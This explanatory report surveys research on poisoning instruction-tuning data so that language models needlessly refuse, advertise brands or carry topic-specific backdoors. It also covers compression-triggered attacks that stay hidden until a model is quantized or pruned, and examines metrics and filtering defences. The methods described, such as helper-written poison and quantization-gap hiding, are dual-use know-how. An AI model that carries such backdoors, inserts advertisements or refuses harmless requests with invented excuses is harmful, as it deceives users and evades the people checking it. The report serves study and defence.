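# Poisoned instruction data that makes language models refuse or advertise, and what happens when the models are compressed

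## Background: instruction tuning, poisoned data and compressed models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on pairs of instructions and good answers, and many people who run one on their own computer compress it first so that it fits in memory. Attackers can exploit both steps. Someone who plants doctored pairs in the training data can make the assistant refuse harmless requests or mention a brand that nobody asked about. Someone who publishes a model can make the same misbehaviour appear only after a user compresses it. Researchers demonstrated attacks through instruction data in 2023 and attacks through compression in 2024. The claim that compression makes poisoning stronger is easily confused with the claim that it mainly hides the misbehaviour until people have finished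 checking the model.

### Instruction tuning

A language model is first pretrained to continue text from a very large corpus, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining gives it a great deal of knowledge, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks. To fix this, developers use instruction tuning. They collect pairs of instructions and answers, such as "Give me three ideas for a fun dinner party" and "Host a murder mystery, set up a taco bar, or have every guest cook a dish from childhood". Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it computes with, to make each answer more likely after its instruction. Given enough varied pairs, the model also learns to answer instructions that appeared in none of them.

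Instruction tuning needs little data by the standards of pretraining. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) lists several commonly used datasets, including LIMA, with 1,000 instruction-response pairs, a cleaned version of Alpaca, with 52,000, and Tülu-v2, with 326,000. Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced the LIMA dataset in *LIMA* (2023), where they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only those 1,000 pairs. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

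Only 13 of the experiment's 1,000 training pairs showed the assistant refusing a toxic or malicious request, in whole or in part, yet the finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. The 13 pairs may not explain all of this, since the pretrained model could already have had some tendency to respond safely. Still, it seems to take very few examples to teach a model to refuse.

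Later work supports the general idea. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a given level of performance on a task. It finds that a few kilobytes can be enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, instruction following and translation, which is much more complex than mentioning a brand.

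The effects of fine-tuning can also spread well beyond the topic of the examples. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code starts recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to explain. When researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the model learns something broader than the literal content of the examples. A poisoner relies on this, because users' requests will not be the ones in the doctored data.

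### Poisoned data

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as the deliberate injection of crafted malicious examples into a training set to manipulate the resulting model. Some attackers want the model to perform badly, but the attacks in this report need a model that works well in most respects, since few people would keep using a broken one. The poison ratio is the share of the fine-tuning examples that the attacker has doctored. For example, 520 doctored pairs in a dataset of 52,000 make a ratio of 1%.

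Two target behaviours recur throughout this literature, and both go back to *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu and colleagues, 2023). The first, content injection, makes a model mention a chosen phrase, brand or link in its answers. Shu and colleagues chose McDonald's and had another language model write the poisoned answers so that the name would fit in naturally. When asked for dinner party ideas, a model trained on this data first suggested a McDonald's-themed party with guests dressed as the chain's characters. It also listed McDonald's ahead of Ikea and Volvo when asked for famous Swedish companies.

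An over-refusal attack makes a model decline harmless requests, ideally with a plausible excuse. One poisoned model, when asked which US state is the largest, answered that it had no access to real-time information. A user who had seen genuine refusals of this sort might well accept it.

In both cases, the poison acts on ordinary requests. A backdoor is a kind of poison that makes the model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular name or an odd string of characters. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor entirely because the tester does not know the trigger. Content injection without a trigger is easier to detect, since anyone who reads enough answers has a chance of noticing the inserted content.

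The distinction also affects how far one can generalize about how much poison an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their ratio to clean ones. They found the same in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

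All of these were backdoors, though, and the result may not carry over to content injection or over-refusal. Clean examples lack the trigger, so they do little to contradict a backdoor. If there is no trigger, every clean answer that leaves out McDonald's trains the model slightly against mentioning it, so more clean data might well dilute the poison. It therefore still makes sense to report the poison ratio for the attacks considered here, ideally along with the raw count.

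Research on poisoned instruction data began with trigger phrases. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, using roughly 500 examples from each. They included about 100 poison examples containing the phrase "James Bond", some 2% of the total. The researchers then inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen classification tasks that the models had never seen. The models misread 92.8% of these texts as positive when the poison examples had false labels (hostile sentences marked as positive), and 55.6% when every label was correct. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

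In *Instructions as Backdoors*, first released in May 2023, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) altered only the instructions that describe each task, leaving the data and labels unchanged. About 1,000 tokens of malicious instructions gave attack success rates above 90% on four datasets, and the backdoor survived further fine-tuning. Shu and colleagues, working at the same time as Wan and colleagues, used no trigger phrase and aimed for fluent answers that served the attacker's purpose rather than for errors.

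### Quantization and pruning

Developers usually publish a model with 16 or 32 bits for each weight, which is what "full precision" means here. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few values. Suppose a block has three weights, 0.8, 0.31 and -0.07, and the allowed values are -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The procedure divides each weight by the largest absolute value in the block, 0.8, and rounds the result to the nearest allowed value, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0. When the model runs, it multiplies these values by 0.8, so the weights become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

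| Original weight | Divided by 0.8 | Nearest allowed value | Multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.31 | 0.3875 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| -0.07 | -0.0875 | 0 | 0 |

The file needs to store only the allowed value chosen for each weight, plus the number 0.8 once for the block. Rounding introduces small errors, such as 0.31 becoming 0.4 and -0.07 becoming 0, but in a sound model these mostly do little harm. A weight of 0.25 would also have been rounded to 0.4, so many different full-precision models share a single quantized version. Attacks on quantization exploit the interval within which each weight can move without changing its rounded value.

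Real methods use larger blocks and usually more allowed values (four bits can distinguish sixteen). *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes the popular methods LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 as following the scheme above and differing only in their allowed values. In these zero-shot methods, the rule is fixed in advance and takes little computation. Optimization-based methods search for the rounding that does the least damage to the particular model. The most widely used of them are probably the k-quants, which store a weight in roughly two to six bits and come with GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers.

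People quantize models to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. With a zero-shot method, users typically download the full-precision model and quantize it themselves, using functions built into common software libraries. Optimization-based methods need more computation, so one party tends to quantize the model once and share the result.

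For GGUF, that party is often a volunteer with no connection to the developer. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and over 100 million downloads through popular software. An August 2026 audit for *EvoCache* (2026) examined the site's 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF collections and found that at least two independent publishers offered 61 of the 100 most popular models among them. The potential audience is large, as Hugging Face (2026) reported having 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025.

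Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, usually those that a scoring rule rates as least important. Users prune models for much the same reason they quantize them. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) gives half of all weights as a common target.

### Two attackers

The evidence concerns two attackers with very different powers. One, the data attacker, can only supply training data. Such attacks are possible because developers gather instruction data from open collections, from their own users and from crowdsourcing projects that volunteers can join anonymously. Wan and colleagues assume that this attacker can place between 50 and 500 examples in a much larger pool. The attacker controls the wording of those examples but not the rest of the dataset, the training, or what anyone later does with the model, including whether they quantize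 it.

This attacker must hide the poisoned data. Shu and colleagues require every doctored answer to be grammatical, meaningful and responsive to its instruction, so that a person checking the data by hand would see nothing wrong. Wan and colleagues also consider a laxer case, in which the developer does not read the data and false labels go unnoticed. After training, the attacker cannot conceal the behaviour in the finished model, so the only protection is to have chosen a behaviour that users will overlook or attribute to the model's ordinary quirks.

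The other attacker trains and publishes a model. In Egashira and colleagues' 2024 scenario, the attacker starts from an existing pretrained model and has the resources to fine-tune it. They choose all the fine-tuning data and can adjust the weights directly. They can study the code of the common quantization methods but cannot change it. They lose control of the model once they upload it, and they do not know whether a given user will quantize it or by which method, so they try to make the attack work for several methods at once. An attacker who publishes a model meant to misbehave after pruning also does not know other details, such as how many weights the user will remove.

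An attacker who publishes a model doesn't need to disguise the training examples, because nobody else sees them. But the full-precision model has to hide the malicious behaviour, do well on benchmarks and pass whatever safety checks people run before downloading it. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues class this as a form of backdoor triggered by quantization. A user can trigger it unknowingly by quantizing the model, as can an honest volunteer who converts it to GGUF and uploads the result. The quantized model then misbehaves on ordinary requests, with no special phrase in the prompt.

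Success rates from the data-poisoning and compression studies are less comparable than they look. Both lines of research use McDonald's as a test phrase, and the compression studies borrow their over-refusal scenario from Shu and colleagues. But the attacker in the compression studies controls the whole training process and can use as many poisoned examples as the attack needs. A high success rate for a quantized model trained this way is therefore weak evidence of how poisoning 1% of the data would affect a model that someone else trains.

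## How success is measured

Experimenters measure these attacks by asking the finished model a fixed set of questions and counting the answers that show the target behaviour. Most of the experiments covered here take their questions from databricks-dolly-15k (Dolly), a collection of 15,011 instructions with human-written answers. Examples include which US state produces the most pineapples and how to take good photos of stars. Shu and colleagues used essentially all of Dolly, while later studies mostly use 1,500 of its questions. The poisoned training examples come from a different dataset, whose original answers were written by GPT-4, so a model that misbehaves on Dolly has carried the behaviour over to new requests.

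### Keyphrase occurrence

For content injection, the usual measure is keyphrase occurrence, the percentage of answers that contain the target phrase at least once. If 600 of 1,500 answers mention McDonald's, the score is 40%. Counting requires no judgement, and unattacked models score close to zero. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, the original Phi-2 model mentioned McDonald's in 0.07% of its answers, or one in 1,500. A few Dolly questions may call for the name, but too few to affect the results.

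A mention of a brand is not necessarily an advertisement. When Shu and colleagues asked a poisoned model for an unpopular opinion, it answered that "McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain". In another answer, a poisoned model explained a technique that programs use to exchange data and added that many companies, including McDonald's, rely on it. In a third, it invented a Calvin and Hobbes comic strip in which the boy persuades his tiger to go there for a burger. All three answers count equally as successes.

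Counting each answer only once also hides how conspicuous the attack is. An answer that repeats the advertised name many times scores the same as one that mentions it once, but users are much more likely to notice that something is wrong with the first. For their pruning experiments, Egashira and colleagues had a language model rewrite the poisoned answers to include the name at least five times each.

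### Informative refusal

Refusals are harder to count. A program could search for "sorry" or "I cannot", but some answers apologize or use other typical refusal phrases and then help anyway. One of Shu and colleagues' poisoned training examples was supposed to show a refusal to name three South American countries. Instead, it begins "As an AI language model, I can certainly answer your question" and then lists Brazil, Argentina and Colombia.

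Shu and colleagues therefore used a judge model, a language model that reads each answer and classifies it. They defined an informative refusal as an answer that declines the request and gives a reason for doing so. Their judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, had to choose one of four options:

| Option | Meaning | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The answer refuses without giving a reason | No |
| B | The answer refuses and gives a reason | Yes |
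| C | The answer complies, for example by answering the question | No |
| D | None of these | No |

The instructions for option B include answers that mention an AI model's limitations and answers that ask for more information. This category is rather broad, since a request for clarification can be reasonable. Shu and colleagues also gave their judge the answer without the question, so it could not directly distinguish a needless refusal from a justified one, such as declining to describe a photograph that the user forgot to attach.

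Some of the answers the judge put in category B are borderline. When asked how airplanes fly, a poisoned model replied that it could give a general answer but not a detailed one, which would require a thorough understanding of aerodynamics, and then gave neither. Most people would probably call this a refusal, but it is not quite explicit, and another judge could reasonably disagree.

Requiring a reason makes sense for an attacker who wants users to accept the refusal as normal, but it means the score can badly understate how unhelpful a model has become. Shu and colleagues compared their method with a crude attack that used one stock reply for every poisoned example. In that reply, the assistant apologizes and says that it lacks "the capability to follow the given instruction", which is not a specific reason and so belongs in category A. They also removed duplicates of the stock reply before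 judging. A model that gave this reply to 900 of 1,000 questions would therefore score about 0%, while a model that gave a different specific reason for refusing each of 100 questions, and still answered most of the others, would score 10%. In the experiment, the crude attack produced fewer informative refusals as the share of poisoned data rose, because the model had learned to give the stock reply instead.

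Shu and colleagues' counts also leave out any refusal that does not contain "as an AI", a phrase found in the refusals they trained on. They discarded all answers without the phrase to avoid sending some 15,000 answers per model to the judge.

### Differences between judges

Later studies kept the four options but changed the judge and some of the judging rules. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The others used OpenAI's paid commercial models.

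| Study | Judge | Dolly questions | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | About 15,000 | Discards answers without "as an AI" |
| *Exploiting LLM Quantization* | GPT-4 | 1,500 | Same judging prompt as Shu and colleagues |
| *Mind the Gap* | GPT-4o-mini | Follows the two studies above | Same judging prompt |
| *Fewer Weights, More Problems* | GPT-4.1-mini | 1,500 | Same judging prompt, but no search for "as an AI" |
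| Song and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 1,500 stated, apparently about 150 in most cases | Word search if the judge reaches its length limit |

Dropping the search for "as an AI" can only raise the number of refusals counted. One of the new training examples in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* is a refusal to name three South American countries because of "proprietary content agreements". A model that learned to refuse in this style would have a high refusal rate in that study but a rate close to zero under Shu and colleagues' procedure. A higher refusal rate in a later paper is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a stronger attack.

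Song and colleagues' word search is looser in a different way. If the judge had not chosen an option within its limit of 256 tokens, they counted the output as an over-refusal when it contained a word such as "cannot", "unable" or "sorry" and exceeded a length of 64 (they don't give the unit). This rule also counts refusals that give no reason, and perhaps even a helpful explanation of why penguins cannot fly. They don't report how often they used it. It can't have miscounted helpful answers very often, though, because the unattacked models score only 0% to 4% under the same procedure.

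None of these studies seems to have had two judge models classify the same answers, so there is no direct measurement of how much the judges disagree. Shu and colleagues checked some of GPT-3.5-turbo's verdicts by hand and found that the model "largely agrees" with their own judgments, but they give no rate of agreement. They suggest a broader comparison with human judges as future work.

The best available evidence is indirect. Shu and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to rate the quality of answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions scored out of ten by a judge model. GPT-3.5-turbo's average score fell from 8.93 for the clean answers to 6.71 for answers from the over-refusal attack. GPT-4's fell much further, from 8.07 to 4.36.

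These figures can't be converted into an error rate, because rating quality is a different task from recognizing a refusal. GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote the refusals, and it might rate its own output too highly. But the gap is large enough to justify distrusting small differences between studies that use different judges.

### Benchmarks for ordinary over-refusal

Developers also measure needless refusals because safety training, even without poisoning, can make a model refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The benchmark XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) applies the same idea to about 80,000 prompts, which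 language models rewrote to sound harmful without being harmful.

Benchmarks such as XSTest test for poor judgement near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, whereas most of Dolly's questions are nowhere near it. An overcautious but unpoisoned model might refuse many XSTest prompts and still answer a question about which state grows the most pineapples. A model poisoned to refuse broadly would refuse both. A high refusal rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, but excessive caution is unlikely to explain a high rate on Dolly.

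### How many questions are enough

A refusal rate is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different figure. For a rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The highest refusal rate in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* is 39.1%, measured on 1,500 questions. The formula gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, so the rate for all questions of this sort is probably between 36.6% and 41.6%.

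Song and colleagues also state that they used 1,500 questions, but most of their refusal rates suggest a smaller number. With 150 questions, each refusal adds two thirds of a percentage point, so the only possible rates are 0%, 0.67%, 1.33%, 2% and so on. Of the 80 refusal rates in their main results, 77 match these values. If they had used 1,500 questions throughout, each refusal would have added one fifteenth of a point, and we would expect only about one rate in ten to match.

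The three exceptions are 4.13%, 4.33% and 80.47%, which correspond to 62, 65 and 1,207 refusals out of 1,500. All three come from one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, under Song and colleagues' own attack, so they seem to have used the full set at least in that case. Most of their content injection rates also fit 1,500 questions. Perhaps they tested refusals on fewer questions because scoring refusals needs a judge, but this would not explain why the injection rates for their smallest Llama model also fit 150 questions.

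The margin of error is much larger with 150 responses than with 1,500. Song and colleagues report a refusal rate of 72.67% for a quantized version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If this means 109 refusals out of 150, the margin is 7.1 points, and the plausible range is about 66% to 80%. Their best result, 86% for the Qwen model with the three exceptions, is more ambiguous because it could be 129 out of 150, with a margin of 5.6 points, or 1,290 out of 1,500, with a margin of 1.8 points.

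Sampling error can't plausibly explain their largest differences. On the same Llama model and with the same quantization method, the attack from *Exploiting LLM Quantization* reached 25.33%, which is 47 points lower. But smaller differences could easily be chance, such as the one between two earlier attacks that they reproduced with LLM.int8() quantization, which scored 18.00% and 24.67%, or 27 and 37 refusals out of 150.

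Small samples also weaken claims that an attack is well hidden. Finding no refusals among 150 answers is still compatible with a true refusal rate of nearly 2%. With 1,500 answers, that upper limit falls to about 0.2%.

The formula accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions, not for the judge's mistakes or for variation in results when the same attack is repeated on a newly trained model. Shu and colleagues examined part of this variation by repeating their training runs with three random selections of poisoned examples. Published rates from a single run are probably less certain than their margins of error suggest.

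### Measures of stealth

An attack also has to escape notice. For the data attacker, this depends mainly on how natural the text looks. Shu and colleagues applied three automatic measures of text quality to both the poisoned examples and the finished model's answers.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, in their case Vicuna-7B. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

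where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. Clumsy insertions raise perplexity. But a low value only shows that the text is predictable, and refusals are full of stock phrases. Shu and colleagues' poisoned refusals averaged 3.68, slightly lower than the 3.90 of the answers they replaced, so a filter that removes text with high perplexity would tend to keep them.

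The coherence score estimates how closely an answer is related to its instruction. A separate model converts the instruction and the answer into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Texts on the same subject score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. A refusal can score high by repeating the topic of the question.

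Coherence scores can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Inserting "at McDonald's" at a random point in a good answer scored 0.58, while having a language model write the name in naturally scored 0.51. The random insertion scores higher because it leaves nearly all of the answer intact, although a human reader would surely find it odder.

MAUVE compares whole collections of text. It estimates how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of reference answers, from 0 to 1, with higher scores for closer matches. It can detect that a model has started giving the same reply to everything, which might not be obvious from any single answer. Small differences in score mean little, however. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, the clean version of the largest model scored 0.81 and several poisoned versions scored as high as 0.88 or 0.89, although poisoning is unlikely to have improved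 them.

Researchers also check that an attacked model still does well on standard benchmarks, because users often choose models by their scores. Two of the most common are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true statements from common misconceptions. These tests show whether an attack has damaged the model's general abilities, but they reveal almost nothing about the attack itself, because a model that only has to pick an option has little opportunity to refuse or mention a brand. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, a quantized version of Gemma-2b that refused 39.1% of ordinary requests scored 35.9% on MMLU, while the full-precision version, which refused almost none, scored 36.2%.

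An unchanged benchmark score can also be uninformative when the clean model performs near chance, because there is little performance for the attack to damage. Shu and colleagues found no significant loss on MMLU in poisoned versions of OPT-1.3B, but the clean model had scored only 25.4%, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

For an attacker who publishes a model, the most relevant measure is the gap between the model's behaviour at full precision and after compression. The attacked Gemma-2b refused 0.73% of requests at full precision and 39.1% after FP4 quantization, a gap of 38.4 percentage points. When the gap is large, someone who tested only the published version would miss the problem.

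To attribute the gap to the attack, one also needs to know how compression affects a clean model. In its main refusal results, *Exploiting LLM Quantization* gives figures for clean models only in full precision. The later paper *Mind the Gap* reports that clean models refused at most 2.6% of requests at any level of GGUF quantization, so quantization alone cannot account for gaps of 20 points or more. Pruning has a larger effect. Egashira and colleagues found that one common form, which sets two of every four weights to zero, raised the refusal rate of a clean OLMo-2-7B model from 2.5% to 8.7%.

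A low attack score means little unless the compressed model still works. At the lowest GGUF setting, the original Qwen2.5-3b model never refused and never mentioned McDonald's, but it also scored 0% on MMLU, evidently because it was too damaged to do much.

Even a large and well-controlled gap between the quantized and full-precision models does not show whether compression made the behaviour stronger, because the attacker deliberately removed the behaviour from the full-precision model. Testing whether quantization amplifies an attack would require comparing the quantized model with the full-precision model as it was before that removal.

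## Experiments in which the attacker supplies only data

Much of the evidence on planting refusals or advertisements through data alone comes from one method, AutoPoison, which Shu and colleagues introduced in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. Later researchers limited such attacks to single topics, tried them on larger models and used them against safety filters. But many measured something other than refusals or advertisements, so their success rates are less direct evidence on this question than they appear.

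### How AutoPoison makes its data

The attacker takes an ordinary instruction, such as a request for dinner party ideas, from an existing dataset. They put a hidden request in front of it and send both to a helper model, a language model that writes the poisoned answers. For content injection, the hidden request is to include "McDonald's" in the answer. For an over-refusal attack, it is to explain why the helper cannot answer. The attacker then deletes the hidden request and stores the helper's answer with the original instruction.

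In symbols, a clean example is a pair (*p*, *r*) of an instruction and its answer. If *h* is the hidden request and *O* is the helper, the poisoned answer is

*r*′ = *O*(*h* + *p*),

and the stored example is (*p*, *r*′). A model trained on enough of these pairs starts to answer as if *h* came before every instruction, even though *h* appears nowhere in the data. Someone who inspects the dataset sees only a normal question with a fluent answer.

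The helper's text reads better than the random insertions and stock apologies that Shu and colleagues tried for comparison, because the helper writes the whole answer around the brand or gives an excuse that fits the question. Answers with a random insertion had a perplexity of 7.38, against 4.86 for AutoPoison's. The difference was larger for refusals. The stock apology had a coherence score of 0.04 because it isn't specific to any question, while AutoPoison's refusals scored 0.59, close to the 0.62 of the original answers.

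Shu and colleagues think another advantage of machine-written poison is that training can make its answers more likely without changing the model much, because language models already assign fairly high probability to text written by other models. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The helper model doesn't have to be especially capable. Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, but Llama-2-chat-13B, a smaller model that anyone can download, worked about as well for content injection. Helpers sometimes answer the question without following the hidden request, so some of the examples counted as poisoned are harmless, and the effective poison ratio is probably a little lower than the stated one.

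### What AutoPoison achieved

The training data consisted of 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Shu and colleagues randomly selected 5,200 of these as candidates for poisoning and tried poison ratios of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Candidates that they did not poison kept their original answers, so every model was trained on the same instructions. They trained models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights from OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022.

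The two attacks, each in an AutoPoison and a crude version, were tested at four poison ratios, which makes 16 poisoned models of each size and 48 across the three sizes. The paper reports training 48 models for the main results, so each of those results apparently comes from a single run. It also reports repeated runs with three random selections of poisoned examples. These can show how much the choice of examples matters only at the lower ratios, because at 10% the attack uses all 5,200 candidates.

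Shu and colleagues report success rates only as graphs, so the comparisons between models are more useful than exact percentages. The keyphrase appeared more often as the poison ratio rose, and AutoPoison had more effect than random insertion. Larger OPT models mentioned McDonald's more often than smaller ones. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater ability to generalize, which would help them apply what they learned from the poison to new questions.

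Refusals followed a different pattern, and the middle-sized model, OPT-1.3B, learned to refuse fastest. With three sizes and one run for each setting, it is hard to tell whether this peak is real or an accident of training, but it is still a reason not to assume that bigger models are more vulnerable to both attacks.

Factors other than size also matter. When Shu and colleagues tried content injection on three models of roughly equal size, OPT-6.7B and Llama-7B gave similar results at poison ratios up to 5%, while the newer Llama-2-7B mentioned the brand less often. They conclude that the more recent model is more robust, but claim this only for the lower ratios. Their conclusion fits this comparison, but one model is weak evidence that newer models are more robust in general.

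The attack did not depend on a famous name and also worked with an obscure restaurant ("Ristorante Pecorino"), an invented shop ("Snake Emporium") and a link to a YouTube video. The invented shop had the strongest effect of the four. The model reproduced the link exactly and included it in its answers to unrelated questions. When asked where to find out what was on the ballot in Wisconsin, it offered the link as an online resource. When asked for the three ingredients of Chantilly cream, it listed sugar twice and then gave the link as a recipe.

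The cream answer also shows how limited these models were. The link examples come from OPT-1.3B, which would be a poor assistant even without poisoned data. But the attack could have been stronger. When the researchers told the helper to act as a "cautious assistant", the resulting data produced more informative refusals than the data from the simpler hidden request.

### Attacks confined to one topic

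AutoPoison affects answers on every subject, so users have many chances to notice it. An attacker might prefer a model that misbehaves only on a certain topic. Yan, Yadav and colleagues made models respond as if a hidden instruction accompanied every question on a chosen topic (*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, 2023). One such instruction was to describe Joe Biden negatively.

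The method closely resembles AutoPoison's, except that all the poisoned instructions concern the topic. The researchers placed 520 poisoned examples among the 52,000 used to train Alpaca 7B, an early open assistant, a poison ratio of 1%. They then asked 200 new questions about each topic and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the answers. For programming, they used 164 Python problems and counted how often a harmless but irrelevant line of code appeared. They also ran AutoPoison for comparison.

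| Target behaviour | Clean model | AutoPoison | Virtual Prompt Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | 0% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| Negative answers about OpenAI | 6% | 34.5% | 72% |
| Negative answers about abortion | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| Inserted line in Python code | 0% | 0% | 39.6% |

AutoPoison looks weak here mainly because Yan and colleagues drew its instructions at random from Alpaca's data, in which only 7 instructions mention Biden and 131 ask for Python code. A random 1% would contain about one Python request on average and most likely nothing about Biden. The comparison is good evidence that a topical attack needs topical examples, but we can learn little from it about how well AutoPoison does its original task of mentioning a brand everywhere.

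The code insertion test is the closest of these to content injection. The inserted line rarely appeared outside its intended topic, and was in only 3% of answers to questions about Java, another programming language. The attack on Biden was similarly narrow. The share of negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and the share about Donald Trump hardly changed.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, applied the same idea to refusals. Their poisoned models refuse to answer harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party. The attacker also supplies the same questions about a different group (women instead of men, for example) with helpful answers, so that the model learns to refuse because of the group rather than the kind of question.

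When 2% of the examples were poisoned (200 of 10,000), Llama-3.1-8B refused about 72% of questions on the chosen topics. An attack on a narrower target, the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, needed only 0.2% poison to reach a refusal rate of 76%. If the 76% figure comes from 100 test questions, as in the study's other tests of this kind, its margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

Al Mamun and colleagues also built a medical chatbot by fine-tuning a poisoned model on 10,000 pairs of patients' questions and doctors' answers. When 1% of the earlier training data was poisoned, the chatbot still refused 23% of questions from patients listed as South Asian, but very few of the same questions from other patients.

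These rates may overstate what an attacker who supplies only data could achieve. The study also allows the attacker to train and publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users add to an existing model. The main experiments trained for 100 passes over the data, whereas Shu and colleagues trained for three. The effect might be much weaker if a developer unknowingly trained on the same poisoned data for three passes.

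Attackers could also poison a later stage of training, when a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *PoisonBench* (2024) tests content injection at that stage, using "Tesla" as one of its target phrases, and leaves the instruction data clean.

### Would anyone notice?

Shu and colleagues describe their attack as stealthy, partly because the poisoned models did as well on benchmarks as clean ones. The MMLU result is weak evidence of this, since the clean OPT-1.3B already scored close to chance. MT-Bench should be more revealing, because a model that writes out its answers can refuse. On that benchmark, GPT-4 gave the clean OPT-1.3B an average score of 2.03 and the model with 10% refusal poison 2.14.

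Refusing to help is unlikely to have improved the answers. Perhaps the poisoned model seldom refused these questions, or the clean model's answers were so bad that refusing was no worse. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that the same attack could stay hidden in a competent model.

Developers have a better chance of detecting the attack in the poisoned data, which they can inspect before training. In the ratings that Shu and colleagues collected, GPT-4 gave clean answers 8.07, the helper's McDonald's answers 7.95, and its refusals only 4.36. A developer who had GPT-4 grade every training example and discarded the worst might therefore remove many of the refusals but would probably keep most of the advertisements.

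They reply that the poisoned examples would be mixed with many more clean ones, whose scores also vary widely. The standard deviation was 3.09 for clean answers and 3.31 for refusals, so the averages differ by only a little more than one standard deviation. A threshold strict enough to catch most refusals would also remove many good examples.

This is true, but it may not protect the attacker much. The LIMA experiment produced a good assistant from 1,000 carefully chosen examples, so a developer with 52,000 can afford to lose most of them. Yan and colleagues tried a filter of this kind on their own poison. They had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of every example and kept only the high scorers, about 9,200 of 52,002. Their figures for what remained imply the following approximate counts:

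| Poison in the data | Poisoned examples before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 520 | 3 |
| Irrelevant line in Python code | 520 | 6 |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 520 | 14 |
| Negative about abortion | 520 | 64 |
| Positive about abortion | 520 | 83 |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 520 | 106 |

The filter was excellent at finding answers that served the question badly, but it did not work against praise of Biden. About 20% of those examples survived, compared with 18% of the clean ones, so the share of poisoned examples rose slightly. The test did not include refusals or brand names. The filter would probably catch unhelpful refusals, as it did the irrelevant code, and might miss a natural mention of McDonald's, as it did the praise, but both would need testing.

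Filtering out surprising text seems less promising. Wan and colleagues suggested discarding the training examples with the highest loss, those whose answers the model has most difficulty predicting. When Al Mamun and colleagues removed the half of their data with the highest loss, they eliminated only 48% of the poisoned examples, about what random deletion would achieve. They suspect that the model had already learned to refuse in its earlier safety training, so refusals were easy for it to predict. The low perplexity of AutoPoison's refusals is consistent with this.

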